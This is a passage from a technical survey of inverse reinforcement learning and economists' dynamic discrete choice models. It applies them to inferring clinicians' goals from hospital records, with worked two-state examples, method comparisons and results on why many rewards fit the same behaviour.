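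David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022) used this reasoning in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They studied emergency patients in the US health system for veterans, where a patient's radiologist depends largely on who is working when the patient arrives. They counted a case as missed if a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but got one within the next ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, as C does.

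They then fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a threshold for making a diagnosis. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnosis decisions. Part of the reason is that less skilled radiologists are less sure what they are seeing, so they should diagnose more often if missing pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. An analyst who inferred a reward from their decisions without allowing for skill would overestimate how much they fear missing a case.

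The 39% estimate depends on the form of the model. The comparison also requires that radiologists at the same hospital and time see similar patients, and that patients are equally likely to return whichever radiologist misses their pneumonia. Some patients may develop visible pneumonia only after the X-ray, so a single return visit doesn't prove that the radiologist made a mistake. If such cases are equally common among each radiologist's patients, they don't explain the differences between radiologists.

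In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer looked for systematic misjudgement by doctors. They trained a model to predict which emergency patients, if tested, would turn out to need treatment for a blocked heart artery. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who rarely benefited. They also left many patients with high predicted risk untested, some of whom later had heart attacks or died. A doctor who was just keen on testing would test more of both groups, so testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones suggests an error in judging risk. The doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

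The deaths alone don't prove the doctors were wrong. Some high-risk patients may have been too frail for the procedures that follow a positive test, or had symptoms that pointed to something else. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared shifts whose staff tended to test more with those whose staff tended to test less. Arriving on a high-testing shift was associated with better survival among high-risk patients but not among the rest. This is much stronger evidence of error, provided that the shifts had similar patients and gave similar care apart from testing.

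Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines the general conditions under which people's decisions prove that they made a mistake. The proof requires a recorded characteristic that affects the risk but not what the decision-maker wants. It also requires limits on the outcomes people would have had under the decision they didn't receive, which near-random assignment can supply. Without both, an unusual set of preferences could explain any pattern of decisions.

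One test for systematic mistakes checks whether a judge releases higher-risk defendants while detaining lower-risk ones. Suppose a judge releases a group of defendants of whom 30% go on to miss court or commit another crime, and detains an otherwise similar group of whom at most 20% would have. If the characteristic that separates the groups matters only as a sign of risk, no way of weighing freedom against safety can justify these decisions. By this test, at least 20% of the New York City judges whom Rambachan studied made systematic mistakes.

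The result depends on which characteristics the researcher decides shouldn't affect the decision-maker's aims. In medicine, age affects a patient's risk, but it may also affect how aggressively the patient and doctor want to treat. When a doctor treats older patients less than their risk seems to warrant, the test counts this as a mistake only if the researcher has ruled out age as an influence on the doctor's aims. The test also can't detect an error that applies equally to everyone. For example, a judge who overestimates every defendant's risk may detain the same people as one who judges risk correctly but cares more about preventing crime.

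Applying these designs to drug doses in intensive care would be harder, because no later result shows what a patient's blood pressure would have been on another dose. Several clinicians also treat each patient, so even if chance decides who is on duty at admission, the outcome can't be credited to that person alone. A more promising approach is to study the first dose after a change of shift, with blood pressure an hour later as the outcome. Researchers could then compare clinicians who took over similar patients, although blood pressure after an hour may be a poor predictor of recovery.

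## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward under which the recorded decisions would be good. Most current methods assume the softmax choice rule, so they search for a reward whose values reproduce the frequencies of the recorded decisions. They differ mainly in how they search and in whether they need a model of what happens after decisions that clinicians rarely make.

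### Two derivations of the softmax rule

The softmax rule can be derived by assuming either that people have reasons the observer doesn't see or that they prefer some randomness in their choices. Both derivations start from the value Q(a) of each action in a single state, measured here in units of the noise scale σ.

In the economists' version, the clinician picks the action with the highest Q(a) + ε(a), where the ε(a) are the unseen Gumbel draws. Apart from a constant that centres the draws on zero, the chance that an action's total is below x is

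P(Q(a) + ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(Q(a) − x))

For action a to win with a total of x, every other total has to be lower. Multiplying the density of a's total at x by the chance that all the others fall below x gives

exp(Q(a) − x) · exp(−S exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(Q(b)) over all actions b

Integrating over x gives the softmax rule, exp(Q(a))/S. The winning total averages ln S when the draws have a mean of zero.

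In the machine-learning version, nothing is hidden. The clinician chooses probabilities q(a) that maximize the expected value plus the entropy:

Σ q(a) Q(a) − Σ q(a) ln q(a)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total, so Q(a) − ln q(a) must be the same for every action. This makes q(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the softmax again. Substituting these probabilities into the formula gives a total of ln S.

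At low pressure in the two-state example, treating is worth 1.39 more than waiting. A clinician who treats 80% of the time loses 0.28 in expected value compared with always treating but gains 0.50 in entropy, for a net gain of 0.22. If hidden reasons explain the clinician's choices instead, the net gain is also 0.22, because the clinician waits only when an unseen reason outweighs the 1.39 advantage of treating.

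Kang's proof that no record can distinguish the two versions uses these results. Both versions give the same action probabilities and the same state value V = ln S, so in both, Q(s, a) equals the reward plus the discounted average of V in the next state. This equation has only one bounded solution, because using it to update two different guesses for Q multiplies the gap between them by at most γ. The same reward therefore gives both versions the same values and policy, and the same probability for every possible record.

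### From probabilities to differences in value

When we divide one action's probability by another's, S cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is the difference in value:

ln(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Economists call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller. The 1.39 at low pressure comes from this formula. At normal pressure, the formula gives treating a value ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 lower than waiting.

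These are differences in value, which includes future rewards. At normal pressure, treatment doesn't affect what happens next, so the whole 2.20 is a difference in immediate reward. At low pressure, the 1.39 reflects both whatever clinicians dislike about treating and the benefit of a better chance of recovery. To separate the two, we need to know how much treatment changes that chance.

Rare actions make these estimates imprecise. With 80 treatments in 100 decisions, the 95% interval for the estimate of 1.39 runs from about 0.9 to 1.9. If clinicians wait only once in 100 decisions, the estimate is 4.6 and the interval runs from about 2.6 to 6.6. If they never wait, the estimate is infinite. With 25 dose combinations, many will be missing from the data in many states, so their inferred values there depend on the probabilities the policy model assigns to them.

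### Matching what the expert accumulates

Early IRL methods write the reward as a weighted sum of features, meaning measurable quantities that the decision-maker might care about. In the two-state example, suppose clinicians gain b for each step at normal pressure and lose c for each treatment:

r(s, a) = b · [pressure is normal] − c · [treat]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For a patient who starts with low pressure, the clinicians' policy leads to 7.7 discounted steps at normal pressure and 2.6 discounted treatments, out of 10 discounted steps in total. The policy's value is therefore 7.7b − 2.6c.

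Any other policy with the same two totals has the same value, whatever b and c are. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this in 2004 to learn policies that do as well as an expert's. Their method, called feature matching, doesn't determine b and c.

Maximum-margin methods choose the reward weights, within some limit on their size, under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by the widest margin. The usual procedure finds the best policy under the current weights, adds it to the list of alternatives, and refits the weights. A later version requires a wider margin over policies that differ more from the expert's.

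As Rawat and Rust explain, this assumes that the demonstrated behaviour clearly outperforms every alternative, which is often untrue of real demonstrations. It can't be true of the clinicians in our example under any reward, because always taking the better action does at least as well as taking it 80% of the time.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, handles this better. Of all the policies that match the expert's feature totals, it picks the most random one, so that it assumes no more structure than the totals require. The solution is a softmax policy, and the weights in its reward are the multipliers that enforce the match. The algorithm repeats three steps:

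1. Working backwards from future values, it computes the softmax policy for the current weights.
2. Working forwards, it computes the feature totals that this policy would produce.
3. It changes each weight in proportion to the gap between the expert's total and the policy's.

With b = c = 0, the policy treats half the time. It produces 7.4 steps at normal pressure and 5.0 treatments, compared with the clinicians' 7.7 and 2.6. The first update therefore raises b a little and c a lot.

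The gap in the third step is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the method gives the same answer as maximizing the probability of the recorded actions. Maximum causal entropy IRL and the economists' dynamic discrete choice are nearly the same statistical model.

The "causal" part of the method matters when outcomes are uncertain. A 2008 version maximized the randomness of whole paths, including randomness in how the world responds, which biased it towards risky actions. It predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes taken by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose turns have predictable results, but it would suit patients less well because their responses to treatment are harder to predict.

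Bayesian IRL, from 2007, infers a range of possible rewards instead of one. The researcher chooses a starting probability distribution over rewards, and the algorithm updates it with the observed behaviour and draws samples from the result. When many rewards fit the behaviour, the samples show how uncertain the reward is, but the result depends on the starting distribution wherever the data can't distinguish between rewards. The original version applies the softmax to the value each action would have if all later choices were optimal, so it models someone who makes errors now but plans as if they will make none later.

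All these methods need to know what other policies would lead to, so they require a transition model or a simulator.

### The economists' estimators

In Rust's method for the bus engines, the nested fixed point algorithm, an outer loop proposes values for the reward's parameters and an inner loop solves for the Q that they imply. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions more probable. The method is statistically efficient, but it has to solve the whole decision problem again for every proposal.

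That was manageable for a bus described mainly by its mileage. But five variables with ten levels each already give 100,000 states, and the work in each step of the usual fast solver grows with the cube of the number of states.

Hotz and Miller's two-step estimator avoids solving the decision problem repeatedly. First, the researcher estimates the policy and the transition model from the record, and from these estimates computes the policy's future consequences once. Second, the researcher finds the reward weights under which those consequences best explain the choices.

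In the two-state example, we can do this by hand. Compared with waiting, treating at low pressure leads to 0.43 more discounted steps at normal pressure. It also leads to 0.70 more treatments, which is one now minus 0.30 that the patient no longer needs later. There is a small correction of −0.08 for future entropy. The two differences in value then give two equations:

- At low pressure, 0.43b − 0.70c − 0.08 = 1.39.
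- At normal pressure, −c = −2.20.

The solution is b = 7.0 and c = 2.2. Clinicians act as if one step at normal pressure were worth about three treatments. The total value of being at normal rather than low pressure, including the effect on later steps, is about 10.

The estimate of c comes entirely from clinicians treating one in ten patients with normal pressure. If they treated one in twenty instead, c would be 2.9 and b would be 8.2. If some of these treatments are slips, or respond to bleeding that nobody recorded, the estimates of both b and c are wrong. The estimates also depend on the form we chose for the reward, and other forms would fit the same policy perfectly.

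Errors in the estimated policy carry over into the weights. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira's refinement uses the fitted weights to compute a better policy estimate, refits the weights using that estimate, and repeats. If the estimates converge, the result is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the actions with the nested fixed point.

### Comparing policies without choosing a reward

Some quantities, such as the difference in value between any two policies, are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that researchers can calculate these differences using the logarithm of the behaviour policy, ln π(a | s), as a stand-in for the reward, because it is one of the rewards that fit. They also derive confidence intervals for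 the differences that are valid even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and the transitions.

Suppose a hospital wants to compare its clinicians with a rule that always treats low pressure and never treats normal pressure. Starting from low pressure, the rule scores 2.3 higher than the clinicians, both with the stand-in reward and with b = 7.0 and c = 2.2.

But these figures count only the reward, not any hidden reasons the clinicians had for departing from the rule. In the economists' version, acting on those reasons is worth 3.6 over the same period, which puts the clinicians ahead by 1.3. If their departures were errors, the rule is ahead by 2.3. We can't tell from the record which is right, so we can't use it to decide whether the hospital should adopt the rule.

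### Methods for many variables

Adversarial IRL replaces the feature totals with a classifier, usually a neural network, that tries to tell the expert's decisions from those of a learned policy. For a move from s to s′ after action a, the classifier computes a score and a probability that the move is the expert's:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here g is meant to be the reward, and h to account for the value of being in a state. The algorithm alternates between training the classifier and training the policy to produce moves that look like the expert's. It needs fresh examples from each new policy, so it requires live interaction or a simulator.

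Rawat and Rust describe a case where separating g from h helped. A simulated four-legged ant learned to walk by imitation, using an earlier adversarial method, but failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. With the reward from adversarial IRL, the disabled ant learned a new way to crawl.

Kang is more doubtful about what the method recovers. When the policy matches the expert exactly, the best classifier can only guess, so D is ½ and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which is no more than behaviour cloning provides. The method is guaranteed to recover a reward from f only if, among other conditions, the reward depends only on the state and the results of actions are fully predictable. Medicine doesn't meet these conditions because treatments have side effects and uncertain results.

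IQ-Learn, from 2021, needs neither a simulator nor a transition model. It learns Q directly and defines the reward as whatever makes Q consistent, r = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. Its objective is

(average r over the expert's decisions) − (1 − γ)(average V at the start) − λ(average r²/4)

Kang shows that the first two terms equal the average log-probability of the expert's actions, which is the objective of behaviour cloning. Only the last term helps choose between the rewards that fit, by penalising large ones. Nothing about clinicians suggests that their true reward is the smallest one consistent with their behaviour. IQ-Learn is therefore more useful for learning a policy than for inferring goals.

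Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, from 2023, goes back to fitting a transition model. It repeatedly finds the softmax policy for the current reward, then changes the reward to make the recorded actions more likely. When it computes that policy, it subtracts a penalty from the value of actions with little data. This keeps the algorithm from predicting good results for an unusual drug combination when no patient had such results. Kang considers the penalty useful and the rest close to Hotz and Miller's approach, with the same weakness that errors in the transition model lead to errors in the reward.

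The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a 2024 model of route preferences from Google Maps. It has 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, and captures how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16–24%. The problem is easier on roads than in medicine because the result of a turn is far more predictable than the result of raising a dose.

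### The problem of one next state

Methods without a transition model have to learn from single outcomes. To check whether a candidate Q is consistent, a researcher would like to compare Q(s, a) with r(s, a) plus γ times the average of V(s′). But the record shows only one next state for each decision, and using it in place of the average biases the squared error:

expected squared error = (true error)² + γ² · Var(V(s′))

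The second term doesn't shrink with more patients. In the two-state example, a patient treated for low pressure has an 80% chance of moving to a state worth 10 more than the alternative. The variance is about 16, so even the correct Q has an expected squared error of about 16γ² ≈ 13 at this decision, with γ² = 0.81. An algorithm that minimizes this error will favour values that differ too little between good and bad outcomes, which can make clinicians seem to care less about recovery than they do.

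When dozens of continuous variables describe a patient's state, no two patients are identical, so we can't average over many patients in the same state as we could with only two states. We also can't repeat the same hour with the same patient.

One solution is to estimate the variance and subtract it. GLADIUS, which Kang introduced with Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain in 2025, trains a second model ζ(s, a) to predict V(s′). The average squared error of the best such predictions is exactly the variance, so the corrected error is

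(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²

The algorithm alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. For Q, it combines the log loss from behaviour cloning with the corrected error, which it applies only to a reference action whose reward the researcher knows. It then recovers the other rewards as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a), without a transition model. Kang gives conditions under which the algorithm converges to the right answer. One is that the two models are flexible enough to represent the true functions, but a researcher can't check this from the record.

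Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) avoid the bias in two other ways, both based on Hotz and Miller's estimator. The first replaces the squared error with equations that hold on average at the correct answer, so noise in single outcomes cancels out. The second keeps the next state's value fixed at the previous estimate during each round of fitting, so the variance no longer affects which fit is best. Kang warns that these methods can still converge to the wrong values, or not converge at all, when the chosen functions can't represent the true ones or the data come from a different policy than the one under study.

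### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs besides the record | When it is a reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching or maximum margin | Transition model or simulator | The expert is nearly perfect, and a good copy is enough |
| Maximum causal entropy | Transition model | There are few states and a short list of possible aims |
| Bayesian IRL | Transition model and a starting distribution over rewards | The range of plausible rewards matters |
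| Nested fixed point | Transition model | The problem is small enough to solve many times |
| Hotz and Miller's two steps | Transition model | Solving the problem repeatedly would take too long |
| Adversarial IRL | Live interaction or a simulator | A trustworthy simulator exists |
| IQ-Learn | Nothing more | The policy matters more than the reward |
| Offline maximum likelihood | Transition model, which may be a neural network | There are many variables and some actions are rare |
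| GLADIUS | One action per state with a known reward | There are many variables and no good transition model |

If the table lists a transition model for a method, researchers can usually estimate one from the same record. For hospital data with a few dozen states, the two-step estimator is a sensible starting point because researchers can check each stage separately. Even methods that need only the record assume that clinicians correctly judge what their treatments do.

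### Goals inferred from clinical records

Yu, Liu and Zhao applied IRL to ventilation and sedative dosing in 2019. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez looked for a reward that a clinician could read. They used data on 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III, half-hour time steps, and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

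They adapted adversarial IRL to work without live patients. To simulate what happened after a treatment, their program found similar patients who had received it and used one of their next states. It started from a cloned policy to keep the simulated patients close to real ones. Intensive-care doctors had said they think of readings as acceptable or worrying, so the reward divides blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate each into low, medium and high, which gives 243 combinations. The program learned where to put the boundaries, and a penalty kept the rewards for all but about 73 combinations close to zero.

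The lowest rewards went to combinations of low blood pressure, low urine output and a fast heart rate. An intensive-care doctor who reviewed the results agreed with the general pattern. The boundary for low blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense as a level to avoid, since a doctor might treat at 55 to prevent a fall to 47. He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards, which penalized bad creatinine levels more than bad blood pressure, although these treatments do little for creatinine. The extreme rewards were similar across runs of the program, but the order of the intermediate ones changed.

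The readable reward led to a policy that matched 64% of clinicians' actions, compared with 71% for a neural-network reward and 74% for the cloned policy, so the inferred goals explain the behaviour less well than a plain copy does. The reward depends only on the patient's state, so it can't include a wish to keep doses low, which the researchers give as an example of a goal that clinicians forget to mention. Most doctors would say that low blood pressure is bad without seeing any data, so the review is good for catching absurd results but is only weak evidence that the program found these clinicians' aims.

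In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) studied whether some groups of patients get treatment that departs further from the consensus. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and defined 200 patient states for each condition. They inferred a reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and scored each stay by how far its treatments fell short of the best available under that reward. They then dropped the worst-scoring half of the stays and inferred the reward again.

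In treatment for low blood pressure, Black patients lost more reward relative to the consensus treatment than white patients did, Medicaid patients lost more than Medicare patients, and single patients lost more than married ones. Sepsis treatment showed no significant differences, perhaps because its guidelines are clearer. The researchers conclude that Black, Medicaid and single patients would benefit more from consensus treatment.

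This is worth following up, but the evidence is thin. The differences are about 0.01 on a scale where state rewards run from −1 to 1, and the data on low blood pressure include only 349 Black patients. The loss measures departure from what most clinicians at one hospital do, which isn't necessarily harmful. The stays that the researchers dropped were no more likely to end in death. Some of the inferred reward may also reflect bad data. Among the 25 lowest-reward states for low blood pressure, breathing rates averaged 38 a minute with a standard deviation of 56, which is possible only if at least one of these states averages more than 100 breaths a minute.

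More recent methods try to infer rewards that people can read. *Discovering Logic-Informed Intrinsic Rewards to Explain Human Policies* (2025) describes a program that works backwards from a goal, building logical rules about what would lead to it. A policy then uses those rules to reason forwards from the patient's condition, and IRL adjusts both the rules and the policy until they explain the expert's choices. The method assumes that clinicians choose the best treatment according to their own understanding, so it could turn a common mistake into a rule. That might be useful, because a doctor can object to a written rule more easily than to a neural network. *GRACE* (2026) has language models write the reward as program code, which people can inspect and run. It was tested on a simulated grid world and Android phone tasks, not on medical decisions.

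The sepsis reward that Tan and colleagues learned from discharge summaries takes a different approach, because it doesn't come from clinicians' actions. The data cover 25,370 stays in MIMIC-IV, with 48 variables and four-hour steps. After a language model grades the stays, training compares pairs with different grades. If R is the sum of a stay's rewards, the model sets the probability that stay i is better than stay j to

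exp(R(i))/(exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

This applies the same softmax rule to whole stays instead of single actions. Pairs count more when their grades are further apart and when both summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians also graded 150 of the summaries to compare with the language model's grades.

Learning the reward from judgements of how stays went has an advantage over IRL, because it doesn't require clinicians to have acted well. But the grades constrain only the total reward for each stay. Training can raise a good stay's total by giving high rewards to healthy-looking states, whatever the treatment, so the reward may reflect which patients were doing well more than which decisions helped them.

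## Why the same behaviour fits many different goals

Suppose a researcher had unlimited hospital records and could learn from them the exact probability of every action in every state and the exact effects of every treatment. Suppose also that the clinicians follow the softmax choice rule, with a discount and noise scale the researcher knows. The researcher still couldn't tell which reward the clinicians are pursuing. This is a problem of identifiability, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

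*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the two-state example, the reward has four numbers and the policy gives two independent probabilities, the 80% and the 10%. A model with 200 states and 25 actions would have 5,000 unknowns and 4,800 independent probabilities. Data from more patients would make the estimates of these probabilities more precise but wouldn't add any new ones.

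### A reward that fits perfectly and explains nothing

One reward that fits is the stand-in that van der Laan and colleagues use to compare policies, r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), measured in units of the noise scale σ. It requires no knowledge of what treatments do. If every state has a value of zero, the future adds nothing to any action, so Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) and

V(s) = ln Σ exp(ln π(a | s)) = ln Σ π(a | s) = ln 1 = 0

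The values are therefore consistent, and the softmax of ln π is π itself.

In the two-state example, the reward for treating is −0.22 at low pressure and −2.30 at normal pressure, while the reward for waiting is −1.61 at low pressure and −0.11 at normal pressure. Since both states have a value of zero, clinicians with this reward would not care whether a patient recovers. If the drug stopped working, they would still treat low pressure 80% of the time.

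The same method works for any policy that gives every action some probability, including one where a coin toss determines each patient's treatment. A perfect fit to behaviour is therefore not evidence that a reward is correct.

### Potential shaping

Many other rewards fit equally well. To construct them, choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

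Each decision now earns the potential of the present state and pays back the discounted potential expected in the next one. Along any path, the additions cancel except for the first:

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀)

Potential shaping changes the reward at each step, but the changes add up to a total that depends only on the patient's starting state, which no decision can change. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged.

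Kang proves the same for the softmax policy. Suppose the new action values are Q(s, a) + Φ(s). The new state values are then

ln Σ exp(Q(s, b) + Φ(s)) = V(s) + Φ(s)

Adding the new reward to the discounted average of these values gives

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

This confirms the supposition, and the equation has only one bounded solution. In the softmax rule, exp(Φ(s)) multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels.

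No other change to the reward leaves the policy the same. The softmax rule implies ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and writing out Q gives

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Cao and colleagues prove that, for a given policy and any choice of values V, exactly one reward fits. If two rewards give the same policy, subtracting one reward's formula from the other's cancels ln π and leaves potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference in values. So with the transition model, discount and noise scale fixed, two rewards that depend on state and action give the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

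The economists Magnac and Thesmar had already worked out the extent of the ambiguity for choices made over two periods in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002). They proved that behaviour determines the remaining rewards once the researcher fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen amounts, and the person's present and future preferences for one reference action. If the researcher fixes these differently, another set of rewards fits the same data.

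### Two opposite accounts of the same clinicians

In the two-state example, setting the reward for waiting in each state is enough to determine everything else. For waiting (W), the formula above becomes

V(s) = r(s, W) − ln π(W | s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, W) V(s′)

Reward A sets waiting to 0 in both states. This gives two equations:

- V(L) = 1.61 + 0.9 × [0.6 V(L) + 0.4 V(N)]
- V(N) = 0.11 + 0.9 × [0.1 V(L) + 0.9 V(N)]

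The solution is V(L) = 6.25 and V(N) = 3.51. The reward for treating is then the logarithm of its probability, plus the value of the present state, minus the discounted value expected next:

- At low pressure, it is −0.22 + 6.25 − 3.66 = 2.37.
- At normal pressure, it is −2.30 + 3.51 − 3.41 = −2.20.

Under reward A, clinicians prefer low pressure to normal pressure. They treat low pressure because they find treating rewarding, even though treatment tends to end the state they prefer.

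Reward B sets waiting to −5 at low pressure and keeps it at 0 at normal pressure. This adds −5 to the first equation, and the values become −11.02 for low pressure and −4.67 for normal pressure. The reward for treating is then −0.22 − 11.02 + 5.34 = −5.90 at low pressure and −2.30 − 4.67 + 4.77 = −2.20 at normal pressure. Under this reward, low pressure is bad and treating makes the present step slightly worse, but clinicians treat because it helps the patient recover.

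Both rewards reproduce the 80% and the 10% exactly. The reward estimated earlier with Hotz and Miller's method does too. It adds 7.0 for each step at normal pressure and subtracts 2.2 for each treatment.

| | Log of the policy | Reward A | Reward B | Hotz–Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating at low pressure | −0.22 | 2.37 | −5.90 | −2.20 |
| Waiting at low pressure | −1.61 | 0 | −5.00 | 0 |
| Treating at normal pressure | −2.30 | −2.20 | −2.20 | 4.78 |
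| Waiting at normal pressure | −0.11 | 0 | 0 | 6.98 |
| Value of low pressure | 0 | 6.25 | −11.02 | 51.9 |
| Value of normal pressure | 0 | 3.51 | −4.67 | 61.9 |

Let D be the value of normal pressure minus the value of low pressure. Treating raises the chance of recovery by 0.4, so at a discount of 0.9 it adds 0.36 × D to the future. The whole advantage of treating at low pressure has to be 1.39, which means that

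r(L, T) − r(L, W) = 1.39 − 0.36 × D

D is −2.7 for reward A, 0 for the log of the policy, 6.4 for reward B and 10.0 for the Hotz–Miller reward. The record fits any value of D, and it is the only unknown left in this example apart from a constant added to every reward.

The record does identify the difference between treating and waiting at normal pressure, which is −2.20 in every column.

### When less is known

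The ambiguity is much greater if clinicians always choose the best action. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that behaviour then shows which action is best but not by how much. If clinicians treated every patient with low pressure, we would learn only that r(L, T) − r(L, W) + 0.36 × D is not negative. A reward of zero everywhere would fit too, because every action would then be optimal. So some inconsistency in clinicians' choices is useful, provided it is the kind of noise the softmax rule assumes.

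*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that an algorithm may return one of these empty rewards. Its remedies are to penalize rewards that make unrecorded actions look optimal, and to choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. These rules avoid useless rewards, but many others would still fit the observed behaviour.

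An unknown discount adds to the ambiguity. Magnac and Thesmar cite an earlier result by Charles Manski that for any forward-looking model, there is a model in which people ignore the future that predicts the same behaviour. If γ is 0 and waiting earns 0, the fit is again perfect when treating earns 1.39 at low pressure and −2.20 at normal pressure. To estimate the discount, a researcher needs two situations in which an action has the same current value but different future consequences. Differences in behaviour between them then show how much weight people give to the future.

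The scale of the reward is also arbitrary, since doubling all the rewards and the noise scale leaves behaviour unchanged, as with IRLEED's parameters. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, adds that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the number of decisions is fixed or otherwise controlled. In hospital, treatment can affect how long a patient stays, so a positive constant would favour longer stays.

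Behaviour also gives no information about rewards in situations that never arise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a given starting distribution and transition model, rewards can be identified only up to potential shaping and changes in situations that the behaviour never reaches.

### Which questions still have one answer

The ambiguity matters only for questions whose answers depend on which of the fitting rewards is correct. This table shows how often clinicians would treat low pressure after three changes to the two-state example, as percentages:

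| Change | Log of the policy | Reward A | Reward B | Hotz–Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Every treatment costs 1 more | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| The drug always restores normal pressure | 80 | 75 | 88 | 91 |
| Nothing after this decision counts | 80 | 91 | 29 | 10 |

A new form that makes every treatment more of a nuisance changes behaviour in the same way under all four rewards. It makes treating worse by the same amount under each reward and leaves the transition model unchanged, so the potentials still cancel. The researcher does have to know the size of the nuisance in units of the noise scale.

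When the drug improves, the potentials no longer cancel, because they depend on the old transition model. Clinicians would use the better drug more under reward B but less under reward A, because under A they prefer low pressure, which the better drug would end more often.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) show which predictions of this kind are possible without further assumptions about the reward. Researchers can predict behaviour after a known amount is added to rewards. They can also predict it after an action becomes unavailable, with extra conditions if some states disappear too. They generally can't predict behaviour after the transition model changes, or what one group would do if it had another group's preferences. They can predict the effect of a percentage change in rewards only under restrictive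 conditions. In the example, we can't predict the effect of halving the cost of treating at low pressure, because reward A includes no such cost.

Their study of American farmland shows that this can matter in practice. They compared two models that fit the same choices about whether to plant crops. Both models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting rise in crop returns. But the models' predictions differed, even in direction, for a rise in replanting costs, which a fertilizer tax would probably cause.

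Comparisons of policies have similar limits. The earlier method from van der Laan and colleagues can compare policies without choosing a reward because potential shaping adds the same amount, Φ(s₀), to every policy's value. For a patient who starts with low pressure, always treating low pressure beats never treating it by 4.9 under all four rewards, if neither rule treats normal pressure. But with the improved drug, the advantage would be 4.1 under reward A and 7.0 under reward B. Van der Laan and colleagues caution that evaluating policies with a different discount or transition model generally requires further assumptions about the reward.

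Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that being able to predict behaviour after a change is necessary, but not sufficient, for knowing how much better off people would be. We can't even tell from the two-state record whether clinicians think normal pressure is better than low pressure.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which reveals additional ambiguity. Suppose the reward for treating low blood pressure is 1 higher if the patient recovers and 4 lower if not. With an 80% recovery rate, these changes average zero, so behaviour stays the same. With a drug that always works, they average 1. Someone who knew the average reward for every state and action under the old drug could therefore still be wrong about the new one.

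Skalse and Abate also note that the ambiguity matters less when the aim is imitation, because a wrong reward can still help a program copy an expert. But a system that pursued reward A with a new way of controlling blood pressure could end up keeping the pressure low.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually solve this problem by assuming that the researcher knows the reward of one reference action in every state. Rewards A and B both come from this method, with waiting as the reference action. In Rust's bus study, the reference action is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model's specification.

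Kang describes this as a normalization rather than a restriction, because any observed policy is still possible. That is right for describing behaviour, but the choice of normalization matters for predictions in a new environment. Setting waiting to 0 in both states assumes that an hour of untreated low pressure is no worse in itself than an hour of untreated normal pressure, and this assumption leads to reward A. Another common choice is to make the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the example, this gives 0.62 for treating at low pressure and −0.62 for waiting, which is yet another account of the same behaviour.

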